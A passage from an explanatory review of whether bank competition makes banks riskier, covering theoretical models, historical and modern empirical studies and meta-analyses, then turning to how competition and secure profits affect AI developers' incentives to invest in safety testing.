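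The bank in Wagner's model makes only one loan and can see which type of firm it is lending to. A real bank that can't easily tell a risky firm from a safe one would find it harder to offset its borrowers' caution.

### Careful banks that fail more often

In Arping's model, published in *Competition and risk taking in banking* (2019), competition for deposits can make a bank more careful and yet more likely to fail. Arping thinks many bankers would find the usual theory puzzling, because they would expect thin profit margins to call for caution.

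In Arping's model, a bank's income depends on the state of the economy and on how carefully the bank monitors its loans. The chance that the bank fails is c/m, where m is its level of care, up to a maximum of 1, and c is its debt minus its capital, as a share of the most its loans could bring in. Competition raises c because the bank has to promise its depositors more. The figures below compare a fully careful bank (m = 1) with one whose level of care is 0.8.

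| | Wide margin (c = 0.2) | Thin margin (c = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure if careful | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of failure if careless | 25% | 37.5% |
| Reduction in the chance of failure from being careful | 5 points | 7.5 points |

Care helps the bank with the thin margin more, because that bank is closer to failure. Competition also reduces the value of the franchise that the bank is trying to protect, but if the franchise loses less than a third of its value, the bank has more reason to protect it than before. However, a bank that owes its depositors more also shifts more of its losses onto them if it fails, which makes carelessness more attractive. Arping finds that competition can make a bank more or less careful overall, and that it makes a bank more careful if the bank has little debt compared with its capital.

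Even when the thin margin makes the bank careful, it fails 30 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a careless bank with a wide margin. Arping proves that the bank with the thin margin always fails more often in the model if capital stays the same. A bank with a wide margin becomes careless only because it feels safe, so it never takes enough extra risk to put itself in more danger than before. Banks with wide margins may also choose to hold more capital than the rules require, whereas banks in very competitive markets hold as little as they can.

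Arping therefore agrees that competition makes banks more fragile, but argues that it can do so without making them reckless. A regulator who sees banks making safer loans could wrongly conclude that the banks themselves are safer. Theories about franchise value are also harder to test, because competition may improve the quality of a bank's loans while making the bank more likely to fail.

### When competition brings in more money

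In the arguments so far, the amount of money at risk has mostly stayed the same. De Nicolò and Lucchetta defend competition with a model in which that amount varies. People in the model choose whether to run banks or put their savings in them. When competition raises deposit rates, more people choose to save and fewer choose to run banks, so banks have more money to invest.

Suppose a bank has 10 of its own capital and 100 of deposits, and each 1 it invests returns 1.3 if its project succeeds. If it owes depositors 1.1 for each 1 they put in, success leaves it with 33. If competition raises this to 1.15, success leaves it with only 28, and it has less reason to make sure the project works. But if the higher rate also brings deposits up to 150, success leaves it with 35.5, and it has more reason to be careful than it did at the lower rate. De Nicolò and Lucchetta prove that in their model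 deposits always grow enough for this to happen. They accept that the usual theory describes a bank's incentives well when funding is fixed, but argue that it may not predict what happens across a whole economy.

This result relies on the assumption that being careful costs a bank the same however much money it handles. If a bank had to check every loan separately, care would cost more as the bank grew, so extra deposits would do less to encourage care. De Nicolò and Lucchetta (2011), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, found that perfect competition gives the lowest feasible level of bank risk if screening and monitoring borrowers becomes cheaper per loan as a bank grows, or if banks are already fairly efficient at it.

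### How a profitable business can finance a larger gamble

Extra money can also make a bank more reckless. *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2014) describes a bank with a safe and profitable core business, such as lending to customers it knows well. The core business can't grow much, because the bank has only so many of these customers. But the bank can borrow more and place very large bets in financial markets.

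The bank invests 100 in its core business and earns a profit of F, which is its franchise value in this model. It can also borrow X for a side bet, which earns a return of α with probability p and otherwise loses everything. The bet loses money on average, but if a large bet fails, the bank goes bankrupt and its lenders bear part of the loss. The model sets interest rates at zero, as if a government guarantee protected the lenders.

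A bank that makes a large side bet earns p(F + αX) on average, compared with F if it makes no bet. It therefore gains from the bet only if

X > (1 − p)F/(pα).

The usual effect of franchise value is that the more profitable the core business, the larger a bet has to be before it is worth the risk.

The bank may not be able to borrow that much, however. Its manager, who is also its owner, could run off with part of the bank's assets or waste them for personal benefit. If the manager could keep a fraction b of everything the bank has invested, lenders will provide money only as long as the manager does better by running the bank properly:

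p(F + αX) ≥ b(100 + X).

The largest side bet that satisfies this condition is

X = (pF − 100b)/(b − pα).

A larger F raises this limit, because a manager with a more profitable business is less tempted to run off with the money. In the table, a side bet earns 8 percent with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses everything. A manager who ran off could keep 12 percent of the assets.

| Franchise value | 14 | 20 | 30 |
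|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest side bet worth making | 19.4 | 27.8 | 41.7 |
| Largest side bet that lenders will fund | 13.5 | 125 | 312.5 |
| Average profit with no side bet | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| Average profit with the largest side bet | 13.6 | 27 | 49.5 |

The bank with a franchise value of 14 doesn't gamble. The most it can borrow is less than its core profit, so it would bear the whole loss if the bet failed. (The formula for the largest bet doesn't apply here because it assumes that a failed bet would bankrupt the bank.) The other two banks borrow as much as they can and gamble with all of it. As franchise value rises from 20 to 30, the smallest bet worth making grows by about 14, but the largest bet that lenders will fund grows by 187.5.

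If a regulator capped side bets at 35, the bank with a franchise value of 20 would still gamble, but the bank with a franchise value of 30 would not, because it would need a bet of at least 41.7 to make the risk worthwhile. Franchise value makes banks more careful when they can't increase the size of the bet, but it can have the opposite effect when they can.

### When borrowing power outweighs caution

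In the model, the bank gambles if

b < pαF/(pα + (1 − p)F/100).

Both sides are amounts per 100 invested, so the 12 percent in the example counts as 12. With a franchise value of 20, the bank gambles if the manager could keep less than about 15.7 percent of the assets. At 16 percent, lenders would be too cautious to fund a bet as large as the bank needs. A bank with a franchise value of 30 would still gamble at 16 percent, because its limit is about 21.2 percent.

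Martynova and colleagues suggest that a bank's lenders can be less cautious in countries where the law protects them well, which can help the bank take more risk. This might explain why the 2008 crisis hit banks in rich countries hardest.

It is a little odd for lenders to worry about the manager if the government would cover their losses. *Bank profitability, leverage constraints, and risk-taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2019) shows that the result doesn't depend on a guarantee. Some of the bank's lenders have already agreed their interest rate by the time the bank decides whether to gamble. If they expect it to gamble, they may charge enough to cover the risk. They may instead charge so much that the bank's core business becomes less profitable and the bank can't borrow enough to gamble. This prevents some gambling, but more profitable banks still gamble in a wider range of circumstances.

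The bank also finds it easier to gamble if it can promise new lenders that they will be paid before the old ones. It can do this with repos, which are short-term loans secured on financial assets. Suppose again that the side bet works with probability 0.9. New lenders who would recover nothing if the bet failed would have to charge about 11.1 percent to break even, more than the 8 percent the bet earns. If they could recover 90 percent of their money, they would need only about 1.1 percent, and the older lenders would bear more of the loss.

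Martynova and colleagues find that the same bank may work harder to make its core business succeed, because success there lets it borrow more for the side bet. Other economists have explained this mix of prudence and recklessness as a clash between conservative bankers and risk-loving traders. In Martynova and colleagues' model, the prudence and the recklessness both come from the same owner's wish to make money.

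Martynova and colleagues warn that extra capital, like extra profit, may let a bank borrow more later, so it doesn't necessarily make the bank safer. They recommend a high enough capital requirement on market investments, or a limit on the bank's total borrowing relative to its capital.

### Profitable firms in the crisis of 2008

Martynova and colleagues wanted to explain why some very profitable firms lost so much money in 2008. The wealth management business of the Swiss bank UBS earned more than 30 percent a year on the capital assigned to it. In two years, the bank built up a large portfolio of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower fails to repay. It lost more than $50 billion in 2008 and needed a rescue. Washington Mutual had a profitable business serving consumers and small firms, but became one of the most aggressive mortgage lenders in the United States and lost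 $22 billion on risky home loans. AIG, an insurer, was one of three American companies with the top credit rating. It started selling protection on mortgage-related securities in 2005, lost more than $100 billion in 2008 and received a bailout.

If franchise value always made firms careful, these firms should have been among the last to take such risks. Martynova and colleagues consider whether the firms were profitable only because they took risks, but UBS and AIG earned their high profits in safer businesses. They also doubt that the firms were unaware of the danger. Other researchers had found that mortgage lenders knew about the risks and that market prices partly reflected them, and a firm with a lot to lose should have been especially wary of risks it didn't understand.

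Three famous failures can't show that profitable banks generally took more risk, so Martynova and colleagues looked at American and European banks with more than $50 billion of assets in 2006. The banks that had been most profitable in 1995–2000 tended to lose more of their equity between the end of 2007 and the end of 2009. The pattern was stronger among banks that had grown quickly between 2001 and 2006, which fits the idea that profitable banks got into trouble by expanding. But the comparison didn't control for other differences between the banks, and Martynova and colleagues call it an illustration, not a formal test.

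*Charter value and bank stability before and after the global financial crisis* (2019), a study of banks in OECD countries, also found that higher franchise value was associated with more risk before the crisis at very large banks and at large American and European ones. During and after the crisis, it was associated with less risk. Expected government rescues could explain some of the earlier pattern, because they may have inflated the largest banks' share prices, much as forbearance did for the insolvent thrifts that Thomson studied.

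### Who chooses the risk, and how large it can get

The models disagree partly because they describe different decisions.

| Model | Who chooses the risk | Amount at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hellmann and colleagues | The bank | Grows if the bank pays more for deposits |
| Boyd and de Nicoló | The borrowers | Fixed for each project |
| Martinez-Miera and Repullo | The borrowers | Fixed for each project |
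| Wagner | The borrower, and the bank when it picks the borrower | Fixed at one loan |
| Arping | The bank | Fixed |
| De Nicolò and Lucchetta (2009) | The bank, and in one version its borrowers too | Grows as higher deposit rates attract savers |
| Martynova and colleagues | The bank | Grows up to the limit that lenders set |

Boyd and de Nicoló's argument applies to a bank that lends to firms and can't easily see or control what they do with the money. It has little bearing on a bank that trades securities on its own account, because that bank chooses its risks itself. Martynova and colleagues have the second kind of bank in mind, and they expect their effect mainly since the 1990s, because financial markets before then were too small for banks to place such large bets. For a business that can't expand its gambles in this way, their model gives Keeley's result that higher franchise value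 makes the owners more careful.

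## What studies of banks have found

The competition-fragility view is that competition reduces a bank's expected profits, and that a bank with less profit to protect takes more risk. Some studies test one of these two claims. Others leave profits out and test whether banks with more competition take more risk or fail more often. Regulators care most about that question, but the answer can't show that franchise value was the reason. Martinez-Miera and Repullo point out that thin margins also leave a bank with less income to cover its losses.

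Researchers also have to account for banks choosing where to compete. A booming town attracts new banks, and its firms would borrow more even if no new banks arrived. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) explains that the ideal experiment would randomly vary the barriers to entry across otherwise identical markets.

### Towns on either side of 6,000 people

A nineteenth-century American banking law created something close to that experiment. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, studied national banks, which held federal charters. The founders of a national bank had to put in at least $50,000 if the town had no more than 6,000 people, and at least $100,000 if it was larger. The law used the population from the latest census, so the minimum doubled when a new census put a town above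 6,000. Banks that were already there didn't have to raise more money, so the change affected them only by making it harder for new competitors to enter.

The period suits the question in other ways. The government did not insure deposits or rescue banks, and no central bank existed to lend to them in a crisis. Each bank had a single office, so each town was a separate market. More than 95 percent of the towns in the study had only one or two national banks, so one more rival would have made a large difference.

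Carlson and colleagues collected over 110,000 yearly balance sheets, covering every national bank from 1867 to 1904. They followed about 1,700 towns that started below the threshold of 6,000 people, 285 of which crossed it in the censuses of 1870, 1880 or 1890. They compared towns just above the threshold with towns just below it. The two groups had similar records of population growth, bank lending and railway access, so a sudden difference at the threshold probably came from the cost of entry.

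The published estimates cover the ten years after each census.

| | Effect of the higher entry cost | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer | 0.21 |
| Growth in existing banks' loans | 12 to 15 points lower | 27 percent |
| Existing banks that failed | About 8 points lower | 4 percent |

The fall in failures can exceed the average failure rate because the average includes banks in much smaller towns. A fall that large implies that banks just below the threshold failed about twice as often as the average bank. Carlson and colleagues estimated a fall of about 5 percentage points in their 2019 draft, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

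Loan growth slowed soon after the census, before new rivals would have had time to open. It also slowed in towns where no new bank opened all decade. Carlson and colleagues think that banks had been lending freely to leave less room for newcomers, and stopped once newcomers became less likely. Hellmann and colleagues had argued that franchise value also responds to expected competition, before any rival arrives.

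Carlson and colleagues tested the link from competition to risk. They didn't measure franchise value, though they think it explains their results. The banks facing less competition also held more of their owners' money relative to their loans and seized less property from borrowers, which suggests more careful lending. But they may have held more of that money simply because they earned more, and slower growth could have made them safer regardless of their owners' intentions. The safety also had a downside, since farm output per person was lower where it cost more to enter banking.

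Competition made these banks more likely to fail even though their deposits were uninsured. The absence of deposit insurance is the study's most useful feature for comparisons with other industries.

### Rerunning the numbers

Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, reproduced the original results almost exactly. A coding error accounted for one minor discrepancy. Their reanalysis for the Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published social science, also included further tests on the same data.

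The loan result was fragile. When Calef and colleagues dropped the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end, the estimated fall in loan growth shrank from 12–14 points to 7–9 points, which could easily be due to chance. They warn that dropping observations can itself bias an estimate. The effect on the number of new banks also weakened when they controlled for local growth in manufacturing and farming, although this left far fewer towns near the threshold to compare.

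They reproduced the fall in failures at 7 to 8 points, an estimate very unlikely to be due to chance, but they didn't put it through the same tests. A few extreme values matter less here, because a bank either fails or doesn't, but the estimate relies on fewer than 300 observations of banks just above the threshold. It is still the best evidence that competition can make banks fail, and it would be stronger if another country or period offered a similar natural experiment.

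### When states opened their borders

Most American studies of bank competition use the removal of limits on branching and interstate banking in the late twentieth century. In *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (2017; journal version 2023), Jiang, Levine and Lin combined the dates of these reforms with the distances between states. Opening a border matters more to a bank when potential entrants are close by, so the same reform exposed some banks to more competition than others. They found that banks took more risk when outsiders could enter their markets more easily. Like the study of nineteenth-century towns, this study tests the effect of competition on risk.

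Jayaratne and Strahan found the opposite in 1998. The banking system in their study became safer after states lifted their limits on branching. According to Carlson and colleagues, the reforms made takeovers more likely, which pushed managers to make better lending decisions.

But branching reforms changed more than competition. A bank with offices in several regions can survive a local slump that would ruin a bank with one office, even if neither faces more rivals than before. The reforms also set off a wave of mergers. The census rule changed only the cost of entry, so it gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of competition, while Jayaratne and Strahan's result is better evidence of what happens when a government carries out this kind of reform.

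The two results from the branching era can both be true, because individual banks may take more risk when rivals can enter their markets, while the system becomes safer as business moves to better-run banks. Carlson and Mitchener found a similar shift in the 1930s, when local banks that faced a large, diversified newcomer either became more efficient or left the market. Berger and Hannan found fewer failures where banks had monopolies. They attributed this to weak market discipline, which let inefficient banks survive, so a low failure rate is an imperfect sign that banks are being careful.

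### Banks whose depositors stay put

Li and Song (2023), in *Deposit Market Power and Bank Risk-Taking*, tested whether profit from market power over depositors makes banks more careful. When the Federal Reserve raises its interest rate, a bank with loyal depositors can keep paying them about the same rate and earn the difference. Li and Song therefore measured market power by how little a bank's interest costs rise when the Federal Reserve's rate does. For the average bank, a 1 percentage point increase in that rate raised interest costs by about 0.34 percentage points over a year.

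Li and Song studied 3,437 American banks between 1996 and 2020. Their main measure of risk was a bank's risk-weighted assets divided by its capital. Risk weighting counts riskier assets more heavily, so an ordinary business loan counts in full but a well-secured home mortgage counts for half. This ratio was about 7.2 percent lower at banks whose market power was one standard deviation higher. For an average bank, that is like raising capital from 12.7 to 13.7 percent of risk-weighted assets. The difference fell to about 5.6 percent when they allowed for the bank's size, funding, branches and fee income.

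Banks with more market power also lost less on bad loans in the recession that followed the 2008 crisis. The third of banks with the most market power lost 0.83 percent of their assets this way, compared with 1.33 percent for the third with the least.

To check whether these banks simply operated in places with safer borrowers, Li and Song compared banks that operated in only one county with others in the same county, and the pattern held. They also repeated the main test using the deposit rates that banks in each area paid, so that something peculiar to one bank's accounts wouldn't drive the result.

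In the years after 2009, the Federal Reserve's rate was close to zero, so no bank could pay its depositors much less than the market rate, and loyal depositors were worth less. If the profits from loyal depositors had made some banks more careful, those banks should then have become more like other banks in the risks they took. The gap in risk did shrink substantially. A cautious culture would not explain this, but regulators were also tightening the rules on banks in those years, which might.

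Duque Gabriel, Li and Uppal (2025) tested the same idea more strictly in *The Deposit Franchise and the Risk-Taking Channel of Monetary Policy*. Suppose one bank passes on 20 percent of any rise in interest rates to its depositors and another passes on 60 percent. If rates rise from 1 to 5 percent, the first bank's margin on deposits grows from 0.8 to 4 percentage points, while the second's grows only from 0.4 to 2. The first bank now has much more future profit to protect, though neither bank caused the change.

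Duque Gabriel and colleagues used confidential Federal Reserve records from 2015 to 2024, with close to 5 million quarterly observations of individual loans. The records include each bank's own estimate of how likely a borrower is to default. The researchers compared how different banks lending to the same firm in the same quarter responded to unexpected changes in interest rates, so differences between borrowers can't explain the results. Banks generally took less risk after an unexpected rise in rates, and those with the most loyal depositors cut back more. Differences in the banks' capital did not explain the larger cutbacks.

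Higher rates also reduce the value of long-term bonds, and banks with loyal depositors tend to hold more of them. The gain on deposits and the loss on bonds may cancel out. Duque Gabriel and colleagues reply that the deposit business has value only while the bank survives, whereas the bonds still have value if it fails. After rates rise, such a bank therefore has more to lose from failing, even if its total value hasn't changed.

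Both studies test how profits affect risk, and neither relies on the bank's share price. They show that one fairly secure kind of rent makes banks more careful, but not that every kind of profit would.

### When higher franchise value predicts more risk

De Nicolò (2025), in *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents*, tested the link from profits to risk using a standard measure of franchise value. Among US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2023, those with higher franchise value went on to have less capital and a higher risk of insolvency. De Nicolò therefore rejects the idea that higher franchise value goes with less risk.

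An earlier version of the project, *Bank Risk and Bank Rents* (DeNicolo' and Zotova, 2022), covered more countries, with a sample of 1,136 listed banks in the United States, Europe and Asia between 1985 and 2017. It found that a higher Tobin's q predicted more risk once q rose above about 1, which is where banks seemed to have a franchise to protect.

Demsetz and colleagues had found the reverse with a similar measure for 1986 to 1994. The difference in years may matter, since Furlong and Kwan found that the effect weakened over time. Martynova and colleagues also expect that profitable banks have borrowed to make large gambles mainly since the 1990s. Such borrowing would also fit De Nicolò's finding that banks with more franchise value had less capital.

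The models in De Nicolò's 2025 paper include owners' incentive to protect their profits, but other forces in the models can outweigh it. In the 2022 version, the incentive outweighed opposing forces only if rents were unrealistically large.

The project also tests the link from competition to profits. Banks that could charge more for loans or pay less for deposits had higher franchise values, as every theory in the debate assumes. But these banks also had higher operating costs. Banks with market power seem to waste some of their extra income, so protecting a bank from rivals may add less to its franchise value than its wider margins suggest.

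### What Tobin's q mixes together

A bank's share price reflects everything investors expect to earn from it, including profits that give its owners no reason to be careful. Suppose two banks each have assets that would cost 100 to replace and that the market values at 105.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Rents from loyal depositors | 5 | 1 |
| Value of a government guarantee | 0 | 2 |
| Expected profits from rapid growth | 0 | 2 |
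| Franchise value according to q | 5 | 5 |

Bank A and Bank B both have a q of 1.05. Bank A's owners would lose a steady income if the bank failed. Bank B's guarantee is worth more if the bank takes more risk, and its growth may depend on lending to borrowers other banks have turned down. If many banks resemble Bank B, a high q will predict risk even if rents from loyal depositors make banks careful.

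DeNicolo' and Zotova tried to separate these sources of value by estimating how much each bank gained from efficiency, loan pricing, deposit pricing and government guarantees. An increase in any of the four predicted a higher q, but that doesn't mean all four increase risk. Guarantees could be responsible for the link between q and risk, while cheap deposits raise q and reduce risk. Li and Song's results for almost the same years suggest that cheap deposits do reduce risk.

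Some of the connection they found between guarantees and q may be built into the formulas, because both measures depend on the bank's share price. To measure what a bank gains from guarantees, they use the market value of its shares to calculate a fair premium for insuring its debts. They then count the gain per dollar of debt as 1 minus this premium. When the share price rises, q rises too. The bank also looks safer, so the fair premium falls and the measured gain goes up.

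Growth prospects are just as hard to isolate. DeNicolo' and Zotova control for the growth of a bank's assets, but investors may be paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. And a bank can grow quickly by taking more risk, as the insolvent thrifts did.

Tobin's q alone can't separate rents from guarantees and growth prospects. This weakens both De Nicolò's case against the franchise value argument and the studies that used q to support that argument. Demsetz and colleagues could at least argue that guarantees would have hidden the effect they found, but De Nicolò can't, because guarantees would push the result in the direction he reports.

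### Averaging hundreds of estimates

Many other studies have directly tested how bank competition relates to stability. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) collected 598 estimates from 31 of them. The studies used various measures of competition, such as the gap between a bank's prices and its costs or the market share of the largest banks. Their measures of stability included bad loans, bank failures and banking crises.

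To compare such different numbers, Zigraiova and Havranek converted each estimate into a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1:

partial correlation = t/√(t² + df).

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations. With 1,000 observations and a t of 2, which most economists would call statistically significant, the partial correlation is only about 0.06. By a common rule of thumb in economics, 0.07 is small and 0.17 is medium.

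*Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2019) replicated the earlier work and added 762 estimates from 35 further studies. The replication appeared in a journal in 2020. Positive numbers in the table mean that more competition goes with more stability.

| | Original analysis | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 31 | 66 |
| Estimates | 598 | 1,360 |
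| Average partial correlation | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Average after correcting for publication bias | 0.005 to 0.065 | 0.009 to 0.054 |

The correction in the last row allows for the possibility that researchers or journals prefer certain results. Zigraiova and Havranek found signs of a preference against results that favour competition. Bandaranayake and colleagues found only mixed support for this, but their average was close to zero with every main method they tried, and also for the 35 new studies alone.

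An average effect near zero is strong evidence against any general rule that competition makes banks riskier or safer, but competition could still have an effect in a particular market. Most of the theories predict effects that depend on circumstances, and in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model the direction changes as competition increases. Positive and negative effects would cancel out in the average. Many of the studies also had nothing like the census rule to separate the effects of competition from those of local conditions.

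Zigraiova and Havranek reported 13 findings about how a study's features affect its result, but Bandaranayake and colleagues clearly confirmed only two and found evidence against six. Even when they recoded the original 31 studies and used the same methods, they confirmed only six of the 13, although their coding matched the original about 95 percent of the time. The average near zero is solid, but the reasons results vary around it are uncertain.

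### Why countries differ

Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013), in *Bank competition and stability*, looked for the explanation in countries' laws and institutions. They treat any estimate of the effect of market power on stability as a mixture of two opposing effects:

β = pF + (1 − p)S.

The overall effect of market power on bank stability can be written as pF + (1 − p)S. F is the stability gained when market power makes banks more careful. S is negative, and is the stability lost when more expensive loans make borrowers riskier. The weight p is higher in countries where the first effect matters more. If F is 3 and S is −2, the overall effect is 1 when p is 0.6 and zero when p is 0.4. Two countries could therefore produce different results even if both theories were correct.

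Beck and colleagues measured market power by the gap between a bank's prices and its costs, and stability by the Z-score, which is roughly the number of standard deviations a bank's profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital. They compared each bank with others in the same country and year, so national booms and crises don't affect the results. On average, banks with more market power were more stable. In their 2011 draft, a drop of one standard deviation in market power lowered the Z-score by 20 percent.

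Competition did more damage to stability in countries with generous deposit insurance and in countries where the law limited banks to a narrow range of activities. Banks under such limits tend to run similar businesses and get into trouble together, which makes a rescue more likely.

Sharing information about borrowers had the same effect, for a different reason. A firm that knows other lenders will hear about a default already has a strong reason to choose safe projects, so cheaper loans do less to reduce its risk-taking. Competition then brings less of the benefit that Boyd and de Nicoló describe to offset the loss of franchise value.

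Beck and colleagues also considered a hypothetical country that responds to a crisis with more generous deposit insurance and tighter limits on what banks can do. There, the same drop in market power lowers the Z-score by 38 percent. So the rules a government introduces after a crisis can make its banks more sensitive to competition.

Beck and colleagues avoid claiming that market power causes stability. The Z-score also rises with profit, even if a bank takes no less risk. Suppose a bank earns 1 percent on its assets, has capital equal to 10 percent of assets, and its return has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Its Z-score is 11. If wider margins raise its return to 2 percent, the score rises to 12 even though its loans are no safer. The study is therefore better evidence of whether a bank could survive losses than of whether its owners chose to avoid them.

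In *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives*, González found that among 251 banks in 36 countries, those under tighter restrictions had lower franchise value and stronger incentives to take risk. This supports the idea that profits affect risk-taking. It also shows that governments can reduce franchise value by restricting what banks do, although restrictions on who may open a bank can increase it.

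### How much weight the premise can bear

There is reasonably good evidence that owners take less risk when they would lose valuable future profits if their firm failed, which is the claim that matters most for another industry. The studies of deposits are the most persuasive because they measure how risk changes as a known source of profit becomes more or less valuable. De Nicolò's result is a good reason not to assume that a firm is careful just because investors value it highly.

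The restraint is moderate, however. A difference of 7 percent in risk-weighted leverage would not stop a bank whose owners were determined to gamble. The modern banks in these studies also had supervisors and capital requirements, so the studies can't show how far franchise value alone would restrain a firm. The nineteenth-century banks had no government insurance, but their depositors stood to lose their savings and could withdraw them.

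The evidence that protection from competition makes banks safer is much weaker. It had that effect in small American towns, but the average effect across 66 studies is close to zero. An argument about another industry can reasonably assume that secure future profits give owners some reason to be careful, but it would need its own evidence that failure would end those profits and that the firm couldn't use them to finance a larger gamble.

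## The opposing views on competition and care among AI developers

Writers on AI disagree about competition much as banking economists do, though they seldom mention franchise value. Many people who worry about AI disasters think that competition makes developers cut back on testing and protection, while a developer with a secure lead could take its time. The opposing argument, which is older and comes from the economics of product safety, is that customers avoid products that harm them, so firms that compete for customers have to make their products safe.

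### Why racing could reduce care

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) set out an early version of the case against racing while all three worked at OpenAI. They describe a responsible company as one that tests its systems, studies their likely effects on society, and delays or abandons those that look too dangerous. This takes money and time, and the time matters most if the first company to release a new kind of system gains a lasting advantage, for instance by hiring scarce researchers or winning customers who find it hard to switch.

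If one of several companies in a race cuts its safety work to go faster, its chances of winning improve and its rivals' chances get worse, so the rivals have a reason to make cuts too. If they all make the same cut, each has about the same chance of winning as before, but the winner will release a riskier system, which in the extreme case would be barely worth building. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because the companies themselves would be better off if they all kept up their safety work.

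They ask why drug companies, which also gain by reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom in the same way. They think the most plausible answer is that regulators, courts and customers make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause.

The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, and Askell and colleagues accept that AI may not offer one. A company that arrives later can build on the leader's research and learn more about what customers want. Some studies of other industries find that latecomers often do better. Askell and colleagues therefore present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

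Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, takes a similar view of today's frontier developers. Felstead accepts that developers may profit from safety if customers or regulators demand it, but thinks fierce competition may distort the costs and benefits of care. While Hellmann and colleagues wanted to protect banks' profits by limiting competition for deposits, Felstead wants developers to keep competing, but would change antitrust policy so that they could test each other's models or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

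Economists have recently modelled what happens when more AI developers compete. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) found that splitting an industry with a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. In Gan's model, each developer has its own computing power, so a new developer adds to the industry's total. The developers compete for a commercial prize, and those that finish sooner are more likely to win it.

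| Number of developers | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power spent on making models more capable | 11% | 50% | 95% |
| Probability of a catastrophe | 53% | 75% | 81% |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the real danger. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three developers would spend 50 percent, and took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Part of the effect comes from assuming that a catastrophe at one developer ruins them all. Another assumption behind the table is that a new developer adds no danger of its own if everyone keeps to the same pace. Without that assumption, each developer may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

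### Being able to wait and having more to lose

A secure lead makes it easier for a developer to wait and be careful, but it may not give the developer a reason to. Askell and colleagues expect that a company certain to be first would invest in safety only as much as customers, courts and regulators give it reason to. They add that a company able to keep all rivals out would probably feel less pressure from its customers. According to the banking argument, secure profits give a firm's owners a reason to be careful, because they would lose those profits if an accident forced the firm to close.

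Suppose a developer can release a model now, with a 3 percent chance of an accident that ends its business, or test it first and cut the chance to 1 percent. While it tests, rivals take some of its contested profits, which depend on being early. A close rival takes 5 percent of them, and a distant one takes 0.5 percent. The developer may also have secure profits, which it keeps however late it releases the model.

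| | Contested profits | Secure profits | Average profit if it releases now | Average profit if it tests first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival | 100 | 0 | 97 | 94.1 |
| Distant rival | 100 | 0 | 97 | 98.5 |
| Close rival, larger market | 200 | 0 | 194 | 188.1 |
| Close rival, secure profits | 100 | 200 | 291 | 292.1 |

If its rival is distant, the developer tests because waiting costs it very little. If it has 200 in secure profits, it tests even when its rival is close, because an accident would cost it those profits too. This is the franchise value argument. But doubling the contested profits doesn't change the developer's decision, because it doubles both the cost of waiting and the loss from an accident. The prospect of a huge market for AI therefore doesn't by itself make developers careful. Larger future profits do make banks careful in Hellmann and colleagues' model, because a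 gamble there brings only one year of extra profit.

Gan's model leads to the same conclusion. A developer in the model accepts another month's delay only if this reduces the danger, measured as the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole race, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π/(Π + NB).

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, and κ is how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning. Π is the prize, and B is the value each developer keeps if it loses the race and no catastrophe happens. B is similar to franchise value, though Gan doesn't compare developers with banks.

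Developers go just as fast if Π and B both double, because π stays the same, but they slow down if only B grows. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth three times as much as B. When it is worth only as much as B, three racing developers cut the share of their computing power they use for capability from 50 percent to about 8 percent, and the probability of a catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

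In work on AI developers, the closest match to the banking argument appears to be a passage in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* by Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks. Trout draws on a 2017 model by Evans and Gilpatric, in which the owners of a bankrupt firm lose its future profits as well as its present assets. A firm in the model can go bankrupt because an accident leaves it with damages it can't pay, or because it earns too little. If accidents are the main danger, the owners may take even more care than they would in a firm rich enough to pay any damages. If low earnings are the main danger, spending on care makes bankruptcy more likely, so the owners take less care than they would if they thought only about the firm's present assets.

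Trout thinks low earnings are the more pressing danger for many AI start-ups. They lose large sums and have to grow quickly to keep their investors, so their owners probably worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. Such owners may hurry because they want to protect the company's future. Trout infers this from the companies' finances and the pressure to grow, without direct evidence of how the owners weigh the two dangers.

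### When customers punish unsafe products

Askell and colleagues also describe how markets can encourage care. Customers who can tell how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or buy from someone else, and a company known for accidents loses business. But Askell and colleagues doubt that most buyers of AI can judge its safety, because even experts find it hard to explain what these systems do.

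In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market in which one developer supplies an AI model to several competing firms, and the public deals only with those firms. A travel agency, for example, might use the model for a chatbot that answers questions about cancelled bookings. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency suffers reputational damage or has to pay a penalty, but the developer loses nothing directly.

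The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each client then negotiates a fee, decides whether to pay for further training, and chooses how much to sell. For each unit it sells, its cost before the fee is

c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

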